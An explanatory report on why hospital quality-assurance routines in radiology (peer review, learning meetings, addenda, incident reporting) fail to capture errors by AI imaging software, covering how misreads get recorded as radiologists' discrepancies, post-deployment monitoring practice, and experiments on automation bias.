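# Why hospital quality assurance misses AI errors, and how to record and detect them

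## How hospitals check diagnostic readings, and where AI enters

Hospitals use quality assurance in diagnostic imaging to check whether their doctors read scans correctly. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI, sign a written report on each examination. Colleagues re-read a small share of these reports, meet to discuss cases that went wrong, and correct the text when a patient's care depends on it. Hospitals designed these routines for human readers, but machine-learning software now does some of the radiologists' work. It flags suspected bleeding, measures lesions and drafts sentences of the report. Outside imaging, such software also estimates which inpatients are likely to get worse.

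Clinical AI is already common, though surveys of it count different things. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. More than 80% of those who answered used AI at work, double the share in 2023, but mostly for documentation and summaries, so the figure is a poor guide to diagnostic use. A hospital survey by ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI through the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. In the same year, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that writes text, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In the Czech Republic, 67.6% of the health facilities that answered a survey use AI or are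 testing it, most often in radiology, as iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny nemocnic využívají umělou inteligenci, Vojtěch chystá novou strategii* reported. Radiology also accounts for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

### A head CT from scanner to signed report

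When a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT of the head, the scanner produces several stacks of cross-sectional images, each called a series. It sends them to the hospital's image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system), and the scan joins the worklist, the queue of unread scans. Radiologists in a conventional department read these in order of arrival. A radiologist opens the images, compares them with any earlier scans in the archive, and dictates findings into the reporting software, a speech-recognition program with templates. Once the radiologist signs the text, it becomes the report and goes to the electronic health record for the emergency doctor to act on. At night a trainee may write a provisional report for a consultant to check later.

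AI analysis runs alongside this path. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a setup in which PACS forwards each completed CT to an AI server, which inspects the images and selects which algorithms, if any, to run on each series. Image overlays go into PACS beside the original scan, where the radiologist can check them. Summary results go separately to the reporting software, where a dictation macro inserts them into the report, so an AI-computed number can end up in the signed text without anyone retyping it.

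The AI branch can fail before any algorithm analyzes a brain scan. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that the labels on studies and series vary a great deal and are often incomplete, so they are a weak basis for sending the right slices to the right tool. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a British consultation draft, calls for a way to record that AI was unavailable at the time of reporting, because a delayed result may arrive only after the radiologist has signed the report.

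*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) divides radiology's work into nine stages and finds AI applications from choosing the examination to communicating the results. Four uses matter most for the head CT.

Triage software checks the scan for signs of bleeding as it arrives and either moves a suspicious study up the worklist or sends a notification. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) summarises a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, in which tools that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while tools that only sent notifications cut it by 7.6%. For bleeding inside the skull, the average reduction was 4.3 minutes. The article does not settle what to do when the algorithm wrongly moves a positive scan down the queue. The radiologist may still read that scan correctly, but the reading is delayed.

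Detection software marks suspected abnormalities on the image, and the radiologist then has to decide whether each one is real. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, observes in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that this can slow radiologists down. The Royal College of Radiologists lists some familiar failures, such as head CT tools missing abnormalities at the skull base and fracture tools mistaking skin folds for breaks.

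Measurement software supplies quantities, such as the volume of a bleed, and drafting software proposes wording for the report. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) studied drafting together with triage at a hospital whose radiologists had reported 145,063 chest X-rays in twelve months. With that many X-rays, small time savings on each one add up, as would small errors.

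Risk scores take data from the health record and output a probability, for instance that a ward patient will deteriorate. Predicting inpatients' risks or trajectories was the most common use of predictive AI in ASTP's survey. There is no image for a colleague to reread, and usually no signed report to compare the score with. The outcome that would show whether the score was right comes later, and treatment may have changed it.

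### The ordinary checks

Scored peer review is the most formal of the routines. The best-known American scheme is RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). If the patient with the head injury returns a week later for another CT, the radiologist who reads the new scan compares it with the earlier one anyway, and scores the earlier report while doing so. A 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the report, a 2 marks an understandable miss, and a 3 marks a discrepancy in something that radiologists should get right most of the time. The reviewer can add a letter to a 2 or 3 to show whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically. *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*, by Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues, reported that more than 18,000 radiologists took part. ACR's *RADPEER* page announced that a successor, RADPEER QI, would combine scoring with peer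 learning and was due in summer 2026.

Such scoring shows how often a radiologist's readings differ from those of colleagues. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) explains that the definitive test is to compare a reading with what the patient turned out to have, but that doing this across radiology would cost too much and take too long, so the profession accepted agreement between radiologists as a substitute. If two radiologists overlook the same bleed, the reading therefore receives a 1, the score for agreement.

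In peer learning, colleagues discuss cases without scoring them, to learn why a reading went wrong or how someone made a difficult catch. According to ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs*, the cases come from routine work, conferences and event reports rather than from a random sample. In the abdominal imaging department described in *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* (2021), radiologists submit most cases through the dictation software, and a committee reviews them every month. The British draft calls for at least six meetings a year, forbids grading, and puts a "firewall" between the meetings and any investigation, complaint or performance review. Radiologists are more likely to bring their mistakes to meetings with these protections. But the meetings cannot yield an error rate, because they include only cases that someone noticed and chose to submit.

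An addendum is a correction attached to a signed report to fix one patient's record. The radiologist who spots the problem helps to start the addendum, and the referring doctor must be told if the problem affects care. Incident reports are for the hospital's safety staff, who look for harm, near misses and process failures. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions in its issue brief on AI that existing safety systems may miss AI-related problems unless they are adjusted, and advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident forms.

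Complaints come from patients and don't reliably identify inaccurate readings. Mathias Prokop, a radiologist at Radboud University Medical Center, told a European congress in 2026 that the most common cause of a lawsuit is a breakdown of communication and trust rather than the care itself (DI Europe, *Radiology errors in focus*, 2026). In Britain, a statutory duty of candour also requires staff to be open about harm, whether or not anyone complains.

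Few routine checks look for missed findings in reports that nobody has questioned. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (2026) describes one, at a company that reads screening scans in England. The company has a different radiologist reread the scans for a random 5% of its negative reports, because a person with a negative result normally waits two years for another screening scan, and a missed tumour could grow in that time.

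### How often radiologists are wrong

The usual estimate of radiologists' error rate in daily work is around 3–5%, even for experienced radiologists, according to DI Europe's account of a talk by Adrian Brady, a radiologist in Cork. In roughly two-thirds of these errors, the reader missed a visible abnormality. In the rest, the reader saw the abnormality but misjudged it.

Studies of second readings tend to report higher figures because they count any difference between two readers. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* cites a pooled discrepancy rate of 7.7%, with 2.4% major. It attributes these same two figures to two separate reviews, so it is safer to treat the matching results as one estimate, not two. The major discrepancy rate was 0.8% for head CT and 2.7% for abdominal CT. Discrepancies were more common in reports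 by trainees working at night. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants differed from 14.5% of 993 provisional CT and MRI reports, and 5.6% of the reports contained a discrepancy serious enough to alter treatment.

A miss rate depends on whether the misses are divided by all images or only by the abnormal ones. The corrected figures for *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) show 67 missed findings and 32 overcalls (findings reported where there were none) in 1,006 bone and joint X-rays. The misses equal 6.7% of all the X-rays, but most of those were normal. Sensitivity, the share of true abnormalities that readers caught, was 0.86, so they missed about one abnormality in seven.

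When major discrepancies are this rare, reviewing a sample of cases finds few of them. The Medical University of South Carolina's page *Quality Assurance Through Peervue for Faculty & Residents* sets the sample at ten randomly assigned cases a week, or about 520 a year for a radiologist who works every week. If all were head CTs and the 0.8% rate held, a year of review would find about four major discrepancies.

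### Four outcomes, and the ones that checks can see

An AI misread is an AI result that is wrong about the patient, whether or not a clinician follows it. A misread that the radiologist notices and ignores harms nobody, but it is still evidence about the software's accuracy. An AI-caused error is a wrong clinical decision or report that would probably have been right without the AI's result. A captured error is an AI misread that somebody has recorded as such, in enough detail to count and investigate.

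An AI result and a clinician's reading of the same scan can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft arranges these in a matrix for teaching. The version below adds head CT examples and what the ordinary checks can detect.

| AI | Clinician | Example on a head CT | What ordinary checks can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Both find the bleed, or both correctly find none | Agreement, if anyone reviews the report |
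| Right | Wrong | The software flags a bleed and the radiologist dismisses it | A radiologist's discrepancy, if a later reading or the patient's course exposes it |
| Wrong | Right | The software marks a harmless calcification as blood and the radiologist rejects the mark | Nothing, because the report is correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both overlook a bleed | A radiologist's discrepancy, if something exposes it |

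In the two rows where a discrepancy can surface, the usual record describes the report but omits the AI's result, so a reviewer cannot tell which row a case belongs to.

The last row also combines shared misses, in which the radiologist overlooked the bleed independently of the software, with AI-caused errors, in which the radiologist saw something doubtful but did not report it because the software showed nothing. Telling them apart requires some idea of what the radiologist would have written without the software. An AI-caused error can occur even when the AI is right. For example, a correct flag on a bleed may draw attention away from a fracture that the radiologist would otherwise have found.

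The British draft proposes a separate class of AI events for learning meetings, including AI misses, AI false positives, correct and incorrect overrides, and cases in which the AI unduly influenced the radiologist. A department that used these labels could capture the misreads in the third row, which the other checks miss. But the AI annex is guidance rather than a requirement. The draft also asks each reporter for only one learning case of any kind a year, so departments would collect examples of AI events without learning how many occur.

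Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that software reads 1,000 head CTs, of which 100 show a bleed. It misses 10 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 scans, making 55 misreads in total. If radiologists correct 50 of them, those 50 reports are right, so peer review finds no errors in them. The other five reports are wrong. If reviewers reread a random one in twenty reports, they would see, on average, one wrong report for every 4,000 scans, and would normally record the error as the radiologist's.

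## How an AI misread becomes an ordinary discrepancy

To count an AI misread, a hospital has to know what the software showed, what the clinician did about it, and what the patient turned out to have. It usually has some of this information, but in different places. The software's result may be stored on a server that clinicians never open. The clinician's decision is in the health record, and the evidence about the patient may arrive weeks later from a pathology laboratory or another scan. Unless somebody links these records, the misread either goes unnoticed or looks like a clinician's mistake. How that happens depends on whether the clinician rejects the AI's result, accepts it, never gets one, or copies a number from it into the report.

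### The clinician overrides the result

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. As he tells it in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

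The hospital would not comment on the case. The software may not have been wrong, because Scientific American's account does not establish whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was right, and the fault lay in a protocol that called for the same treatment after every alert. The treatment is also in doubt, since she received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor stepped in, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

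The woman's chart could probably settle some of this. A chart normally holds the vital signs, the doctor's orders, the drugs given and eventually a diagnosis, and someone with access to the alert system might find the time of the flag. But a chart has no obvious place for a nurse's reason for refusing to act on an alert. Without that reason, a later reviewer would see a flagged patient who did not get the fluids that the protocol required, which looks like a lapse by the nurse. Public records contain even less. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, based its entry *インシデント 1374* (2026) on the magazine story. Its editors had no date for the event, so they used the story's publication date in February 2026, although the event had happened a few years earlier.

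In radiology, an override usually attracts less notice. The radiologist rejects a wrong mark, signs a correct report and opens the next scan. Some departments give radiologists a way to save such cases. Interviewees in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) described special folders in the image archive, QR codes that open a feedback form, and on-screen buttons for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. All of these rely on busy people to use them. One radiologist objected that vendors sell AI as a way to reduce the workload, so asking for a click on every scan defeats the purpose. Another said that those who do click tend to click on the errors and skip the normal scans. The saved cases, like those at learning meetings, therefore can't yield an error rate.

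Nurses may have to dismiss wrong alerts even more often. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives, and that hospital policy still required staff to assess every one. That is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. But if the true share is close to half, dismissing wrong alerts is an ordinary part of a shift, and filing an incident form for each would be strange.

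### The clinician accepts the result

Suppose a head CT shows a small bleed and the triage software doesn't flag it. The radiologist notices a faint bright area that could be blood or an artefact, a distortion produced by the scanner. Seeing no flag, the radiologist decides it is an artefact and reports the scan as normal. A week later the patient returns with a worse headache, and a second scan shows the bleed clearly. The colleague who reads it looks back at the first scan, finds the missed bleed and enters a RADPEER score of 2 or 3. The first radiologist's report gets an addendum, and the case may go to a learning meeting.

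The hospital now has the original report, the correction, the score and the radiologist's name. But nobody recorded that the software also missed the bleed, or that the absence of a flag helped settle the radiologist's doubt. The colleague may have no way to find this out, and the radiologist may not remember or may not want to offer what sounds like an excuse. Experiments on over-reliance can estimate how often wrong AI results sway readers in general, but to judge this case the hospital would need at least the software's result and the time the radiologist saw it.

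A department that audits its AI may even count a missed finding as a correct answer. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British departments, includes an example audit of software that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The auditors compare the AI's findings with the radiologists' reports and examine the disagreements. When neither the software nor the radiologist reports a pneumothorax, the auditors count a true negative for the software, even if both missed one. Peer review, if it ever finds the case, would record the same miss as the radiologist's error. Elsewhere, the college prefers pathology or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard. An audit that used those would catch some of these shared misses but take more work.

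### The software gives no result

The college's guidance also describes a case about a child. It labels the case a hypothetical illustration, but one line calls it an anonymised clinical example, so it is safer not to count it as a real event. A general hospital uses AI triage software to move abnormal head CTs up the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan. Adults' and children's scans share one list, and the software doesn't prioritise the child's scan because it isn't approved for use in children. The radiographer, who operates the scanner, notices the abnormality but alerts nobody, assuming the software will do so. The radiologist reaches the scan several hours later and reports the bleed.

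That report is correct. A peer reviewer would give it a 1, and although the time stamps would show a delay, a busy shift would seem to explain it. In the college's story, though, the staff report the event internally, discuss it at governance meetings, and change the reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list. Before they could do this, somebody had to ask the radiographer why there had been no phone call. The reason was an assumption about software, and hospitals don't routinely record what staff assume.

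The software produced no result about the child, so this is not an AI misread in the strict sense. It causes trouble because staff may see an unflagged scan whether the software analysed the scan and found nothing, excluded the patient, failed to receive the images, or has not finished yet. A missing flag gives information about the patient only in the first case. If the department keeps flags but does not record exclusions and failures, nobody can tell afterwards which case it was.

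According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the American College of Radiology publicly warned in 2022 about an AI tool that had failed to detect a child's intracranial haemorrhage. Hospitals can't easily look up which tools are safe for children. The Royal College cites work by Kelly and colleagues in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices, and it advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor.

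### A wrong measurement goes into the report

Software measures a lung nodule by outlining it on the CT and calculating its volume. If a dictation macro then inserts the number into the report, the radiologist may sign it without remeasuring anything. If the outline wrongly includes a neighbouring blood vessel, the volume will be too large, but it will look the same in the report as a manual measurement. The hospital keeps the number but may not keep the outline, the software version, or any record that the number came from software or whether the radiologist checked it.

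The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit in which staff compared the old and new versions of nodule-measuring software after an update, using scans that both had analysed. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in roughly 20% of patients the sizes differed by enough to change the follow-up. The college doesn't give the number of scans. Whenever the versions disagreed about the count, at least one was wrong, but nobody seems to have compared the results with a reference standard, so the audit can't show which.

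A change of AI version can also look like a change in the patient. If the old version measured a nodule at 180 cubic millimetres and the new version measures the same unchanged nodule at 240 a year later, the second report will describe growth by a third, which could lead to tests the patient doesn't need. A colleague who rereads either scan will find the nodule where the report puts it, and will have no discrepancy to record unless they measure it again.

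In some departments, according to participants in the study by Chow and colleagues, staff review the software's measurements, adjust them where necessary, and bring the recorded adjustments to AI governance meetings. But one American radiologist said that a radiologist's job was to check whether the software had outlined the right anatomy, not to validate the measurement itself. That check would catch the blood vessel but not a fault in how the software calculates a volume from a correct outline.

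### Why reviews leave the software out

Hospitals designed their review forms around the radiologist's report. RADPEER's scores grade a radiologist's reading. The case template in the Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards for learning meetings has a tick box for an "AI event", but the useful fields are in a supplement for cases already identified as AI cases. In the supplement, the department records the tool's name and version, what it showed, what the radiologist did, and whether the result influenced the decision. Somebody therefore has to suspect the AI before these details are recorded. In the example of the missed bleed, a colleague fills in the form while looking at an old scan and an old report, which may contain no sign of the software.

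A reviewer who suspects an AI error still needs the result as the radiologist first saw it. Running the software again may not reproduce it, because the vendor may have updated the software since, and the nodule audit shows how far two versions can differ on the same scan. Since October 2024, British providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays, CT and other imaging with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. But if a department updated its nodule software in June, the year alone doesn't show which version measured a nodule in May. An event log written each time the software runs would show which version was used.

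Small samples make this worse. Suppose that triage software misses one uncommon kind of bleed in 40 of a hospital's patients each year. Radiologists catch 30 of these bleeds unaided and miss ten. The hospital rereads a random 5% of its reports, and we assume the second readers make no mistakes. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten wrong reports is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that it contains at least two, the minimum that might make anyone suspect a pattern, is about 9%.

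If the second readers could also see the software's original result next to each report, all 40 misreads would count, including those the radiologists corrected, and the chance of finding at least two in the same sample would rise to about 60%. These numbers are invented, and real second readers overlook things, but showing them the original results would still raise the chance, because corrected misreads usually outnumber uncorrected ones.

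Sorting the results by radiologist hides the pattern further. If reviewers find two of the ten wrong reports, they probably come from different radiologists, and one unremarkable miss is added to each one's record. David Larson, a radiologist, and John Nance, an aviation writer and consultant, criticised this focus on individuals in an article written well before the current wave of AI. According to a summary by HealthExec's *Radiology*, they argued that peer-review data suffer from under-reporting and bias, and that a person's error rate alone does little to show what needs fixing.

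Learning meetings also lose information. To protect radiologists, the British draft requires organisers to anonymise every case and forbids recording the meetings. It lets them adapt cases or blend several into one for teaching, and no one can count errors from blended cases. They may still pass on concerns about systems through an agreed route.

Software does not need this protection, so a department can remove the radiologist's name from a case and keep the name and version of the tool. Similarly, the draft advises that a lead for each AI use review the saved AI cases at least quarterly and report significant errors to the vendor and the hospital's clinical safety officer. But the lead can only review cases that somebody has recognised as AI cases and saved.

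### Who monitors the software

To find out what radiologists do in practice, Chow and colleagues identified 36 in the United States and Europe who had experience of AI or an interest in it. Three declined and 17 never replied, which left ten in Europe and six in the United States. Jamie Chow interviewed each for 30 to 60 minutes between April and June 2024, then sorted the transcripts into themes.

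Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI. Many of their projects were still in early validation, so this doesn't mean that ten departments were using unchecked AI on patients. The sample is small and probably leans towards enthusiasts. Chow already knew nine of the participants professionally and worked for a radiology AI company at the time. Practice may also have changed since 2024. Still, in a larger 2022 survey that the study cites, 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologists' diagnoses.

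The most common method among participants was to compare the AI's results with the signed reports from old cases by hand. Only one described using language-processing software to do this on a large scale. Participants complained most often about a lack of time, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid. Another said the profession still needed to define an "AI adverse event" and then set up a system for reporting such events to vendors.

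Most participants thought that hospitals and vendors should share responsibility for monitoring. This is difficult because each party holds different evidence. The radiologist can see that a result is wrong but may not have access to the server's records. IT staff can open those records but can't interpret the scan. The vendor knows how the software works, but data-protection rules may prevent it from seeing the images, and one participant's vendor had not set up a feedback mechanism. There may also be a platform supplier, whose system runs several vendors' tools and holds the usage logs. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that each department name one person to be responsible for monitoring, which at least gives radiologists a contact.

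### Incident reports miss visible harm too

A hospital's incident system may not catch what peer review misses. The best American evidence is *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes. Its reviewers had already identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. They then asked the hospitals whether they had captured the same events.

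Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes a survey of 266 of the events at 154 hospitals. The hospitals had not captured 49% of them, and inspectors couldn't tell whether another 16% had been captured. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for another 18%, capturing that kind of event was not standard practice. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

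Hospitals often captured events without investigating them. They had captured 94 events, and the inspectors had enough information to follow 48. Hospitals investigated 17 of those and made changes after 11. When they chose not to investigate, they often said that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that the harm was a known complication.

An older HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share of patient harm captured at 14%. That figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the newer one also includes other kinds of surveillance, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement.

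Neither report is about AI, and the 2018 admissions came before much of today's software. But the events they covered had harmed patients, and reviewers could identify those events afterwards. An AI misread that a radiologist corrects harms nobody and may not appear in the medical record. If staff don't report half of the events that cause harm, often because they don't regard them as harm, they are unlikely to report many that cause none.

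### Does a corrected error need a cause?

A busy radiologist could reasonably object to investigating an AI error when the patient got the right report. Correcting doubtful findings is a radiologist's job, and an hour spent explaining a false flag leaves less time for unread scans. Hospitals don't investigate every typing error that a doctor notices before signing, and the radiologist could ask why they should treat software errors differently.

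The main reason is that every hospital with the same version of a tool uses the same model. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed at the end of a long night may well find the next one, but a model that misses a bleed because of the bleed's position or appearance will tend to miss similar bleeds in other patients, at any hour and in any hospital that uses it. In the example above, the software missed 40 bleeds a year at one hospital, and the radiologists missed ten of those. If 50 similar hospitals used the same version, it would miss 2,000 bleeds a year, and 500 of them would end in wrong reports. The 1,500 misses that radiologists corrected would reveal the blind spot without any patient being harmed.

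Larson and Nance used an aviation case to make a similar point about people. After a Trans World Airlines flight crashed in 1974, killing 92 people, investigators at first treated it as one pilot's error in bad weather. They later learned, as HealthExec recounts, that the same mistake had already led to repeated near misses. Because those flights had landed safely, each near miss had seemed to need no further explanation.

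The aviation case also weakens the contrast between people and software. Human errors recur in fairly predictable ways, as Larson and Nance stressed, and many radiologists may overlook a bleed in the same place. A model also won't fail on every similar patient, because small differences between images can change its result. The difference between people and software is one of degree, but it affects what a hospital can do. Retraining hundreds of radiologists is slow, whereas a vendor can correct a model for all its customers, and a hospital can change a rule in an afternoon, much as the department in the college's story moved all children's head CTs to the top of the list.

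The objection is a valid reason not to investigate every misread. If software wrongly flags 5% of normal scans, as its users expected when they bought it, one more false flag needs no inquiry. But the hospital still needs to count it and record the type of case and the software version. Otherwise nobody will notice when the rate rises to 15%, or when most of the false flags come from one scanner.

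## How the AI's answer changes the clinician's reading

Corrected misreads can reveal a model's blind spots, but clinicians correct fewer of them when they can see the AI's answer. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated decision-making systems (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*). For example, a radiologist might call a doubtful scan normal because the software flagged nothing. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in clinical software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

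Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a correct result, for instance by dismissing a correct flag on a bleed as another false alarm. Comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's report can reveal this mistake because the two disagree, but it misses cases where the radiologist followed a wrong result, since the two then agree.

### Experiments with wrong results

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulation they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammograms, where 1 means normal and 5 means highly suggestive of cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and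 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These figures overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion. Everyone in the experiment received suggestions, and the correct ones presumably helped some readers choose the right category. A real tool that was wrong 30% of the time might also lose its users' trust fairly quickly.

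A chest radiograph experiment from the same year did include unaided readings. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 radiographs four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They had no AI in the first session and sham AI results in the other three. The sham results were wrong in 12 cases (eight false positives and four false negatives). These wrong results led the radiologists to make more false-positive and false-negative decisions, although the false-negative finding is based on only 24 decisions per session, from six readers and four cases.

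The researchers also varied what they told the radiologists about record-keeping. Radiologists followed false positives slightly less often when they believed nobody would save the AI's results. This complicates logging every result in hospitals, because a radiologist who knows a flag will stay on file may find it safer to order the CT than to justify not ordering it.

Readers also seem to trust an AI more when it is usually right. In another chest radiograph study from 2023, readers' sensitivity for individual lesions rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with a highly accurate AI but did not improve with a less accurate one (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Chang Min Park, who led the study, suggested that people are more susceptible to AI when it performs well (Radiological Society of North America, *AI improves lung cancer detection*). If so, readers are more likely to follow a mistake when it comes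 from an accurate tool than from a poor one.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the newest mammography experiment, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. The experiment used real errors made by a commercial AI product. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cases slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

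False marks had the opposite effect. Among the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly left alone (specificity) rose from 21% to 39%. Chen's team concluded that readers may dismiss false positives, and advised vendors to concentrate on reducing false negatives. But everyone read without AI first, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, which would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. The eye-tracking results fit automation bias better than this explanation, but the differences are very small.

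Other studies suggest that false marks sway readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without a commercial AI tool. The tool had marked at least one false aneurysm on half of the scans, and these false marks made the radiologists more likely to suspect an aneurysm. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, or by 9.6 points among students.

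A wrong AI result can also change how a patient is treated even when the clinician reads the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees read breast images alongside wrong estimates of cancer risk. Trainees changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the correct BI-RADS category. A reviewer who checked only the category would mark those readings as correct.

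Clinicians can also miss cancers by ignoring correct AI results. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore, most of them trainees, read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them all without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. With AI, junior residents' sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% and senior residents' from 55.4% to 64.1%. But the software alone caught about 80% of the cancers at the study's cutoff. Consultants who could see its results still missed 20% of the cancers it had caught, and junior residents missed 28%.

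Those last three figures are not in the paper. They follow from its table of disagreements between the readers and the software, if the table describes the readings with AI. It almost certainly does, because the counts for consultants, senior residents and junior residents then all give the same number of cancers missed by the software, 51 of 250. If the readings were unaided, the counts would give three different numbers.

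### Shared misses leave no disagreement

The consultants in Singapore, who could see the AI's results, missed 68% of the cancers that the software had missed. Part of the gap between this and the 20% is due to the difficulty of the cancers rather than to automation bias. A small cancer in dense tissue is hard for both software and people to detect, so the consultants would probably have missed many of these cancers without the AI. Chen's experiment comes closer to separating difficulty from the AI's influence, because the same people read the same cancers with and without the AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader missed 29% without AI and 61% with it.

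Quality assurance can't detect this extra harm. Suppose software checks head CTs from 1,000 patients with bleeding inside the skull and misses 100 of the bleeds. If radiologists miss 5% of bleeds regardless of what the software shows, they miss five of those 100 and correct the other 95. But if seeing no flag makes them less careful, so that they miss a third of the bleeds the software left unmarked, they miss about 33 and correct only about 67.

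None of the 33 appears as a disagreement, because the software's result and the radiologist's report are both negative for a bleed. A department that tracks disagreements would see the software's apparent misses fall from 95 to 67. It might conclude that the software had improved, when the software still misses 100 bleeds and the radiologists now catch fewer of them.

Rereading a random 5% of reports would find one or two of the 33, on average. It might find fewer if the second readers could see that the software had flagged nothing, because automation bias affects them too. Second readers should therefore see the AI's result only after recording their own reading.

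### When the AI writes the draft

With drafting software, the radiologist edits text written by the AI. a2z Radiology AI (2026), which sells such software, says its product covers 182 findings on CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. The product has European certification but no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

If a hospital keeps both the AI's draft and the signed report, the edits record where the radiologist disagreed with the software, and nobody has to click a feedback button. For example, the draft might describe a normal head CT and the radiologist might add a bleed. Most edits will be less clear. Radiologists also change wording they dislike, move sentences around and add history that the software didn't have, so somebody has to separate changes of substance from changes of style. Even a change of substance doesn't show who was right, because the edit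 looks the same whether the radiologist deleted a true finding or a false one.

An unedited sentence is harder to interpret. If the draft says "no fracture" and the signed report says the same, the radiologist may have examined every bone or only skimmed the sentence. Ordinary templates already cause some of this problem, because they fill a report with normal findings that the radiologist has to change if the patient has an abnormality. But radiologists know that a template is the same for every patient, so they have more reason to trust a sentence drafted from this patient's images.

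The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of a model that drafts radiology reports, argues that drafts should imitate the radiologist's own style. It predicts that familiar wording will make discrepancies easier to spot rather than encourage uncritical acceptance. This is plausible, since an odd phrase can distract from a wrong fact. But radiologists may also read text in their own style less critically, and only an experiment with planted errors could settle the question.

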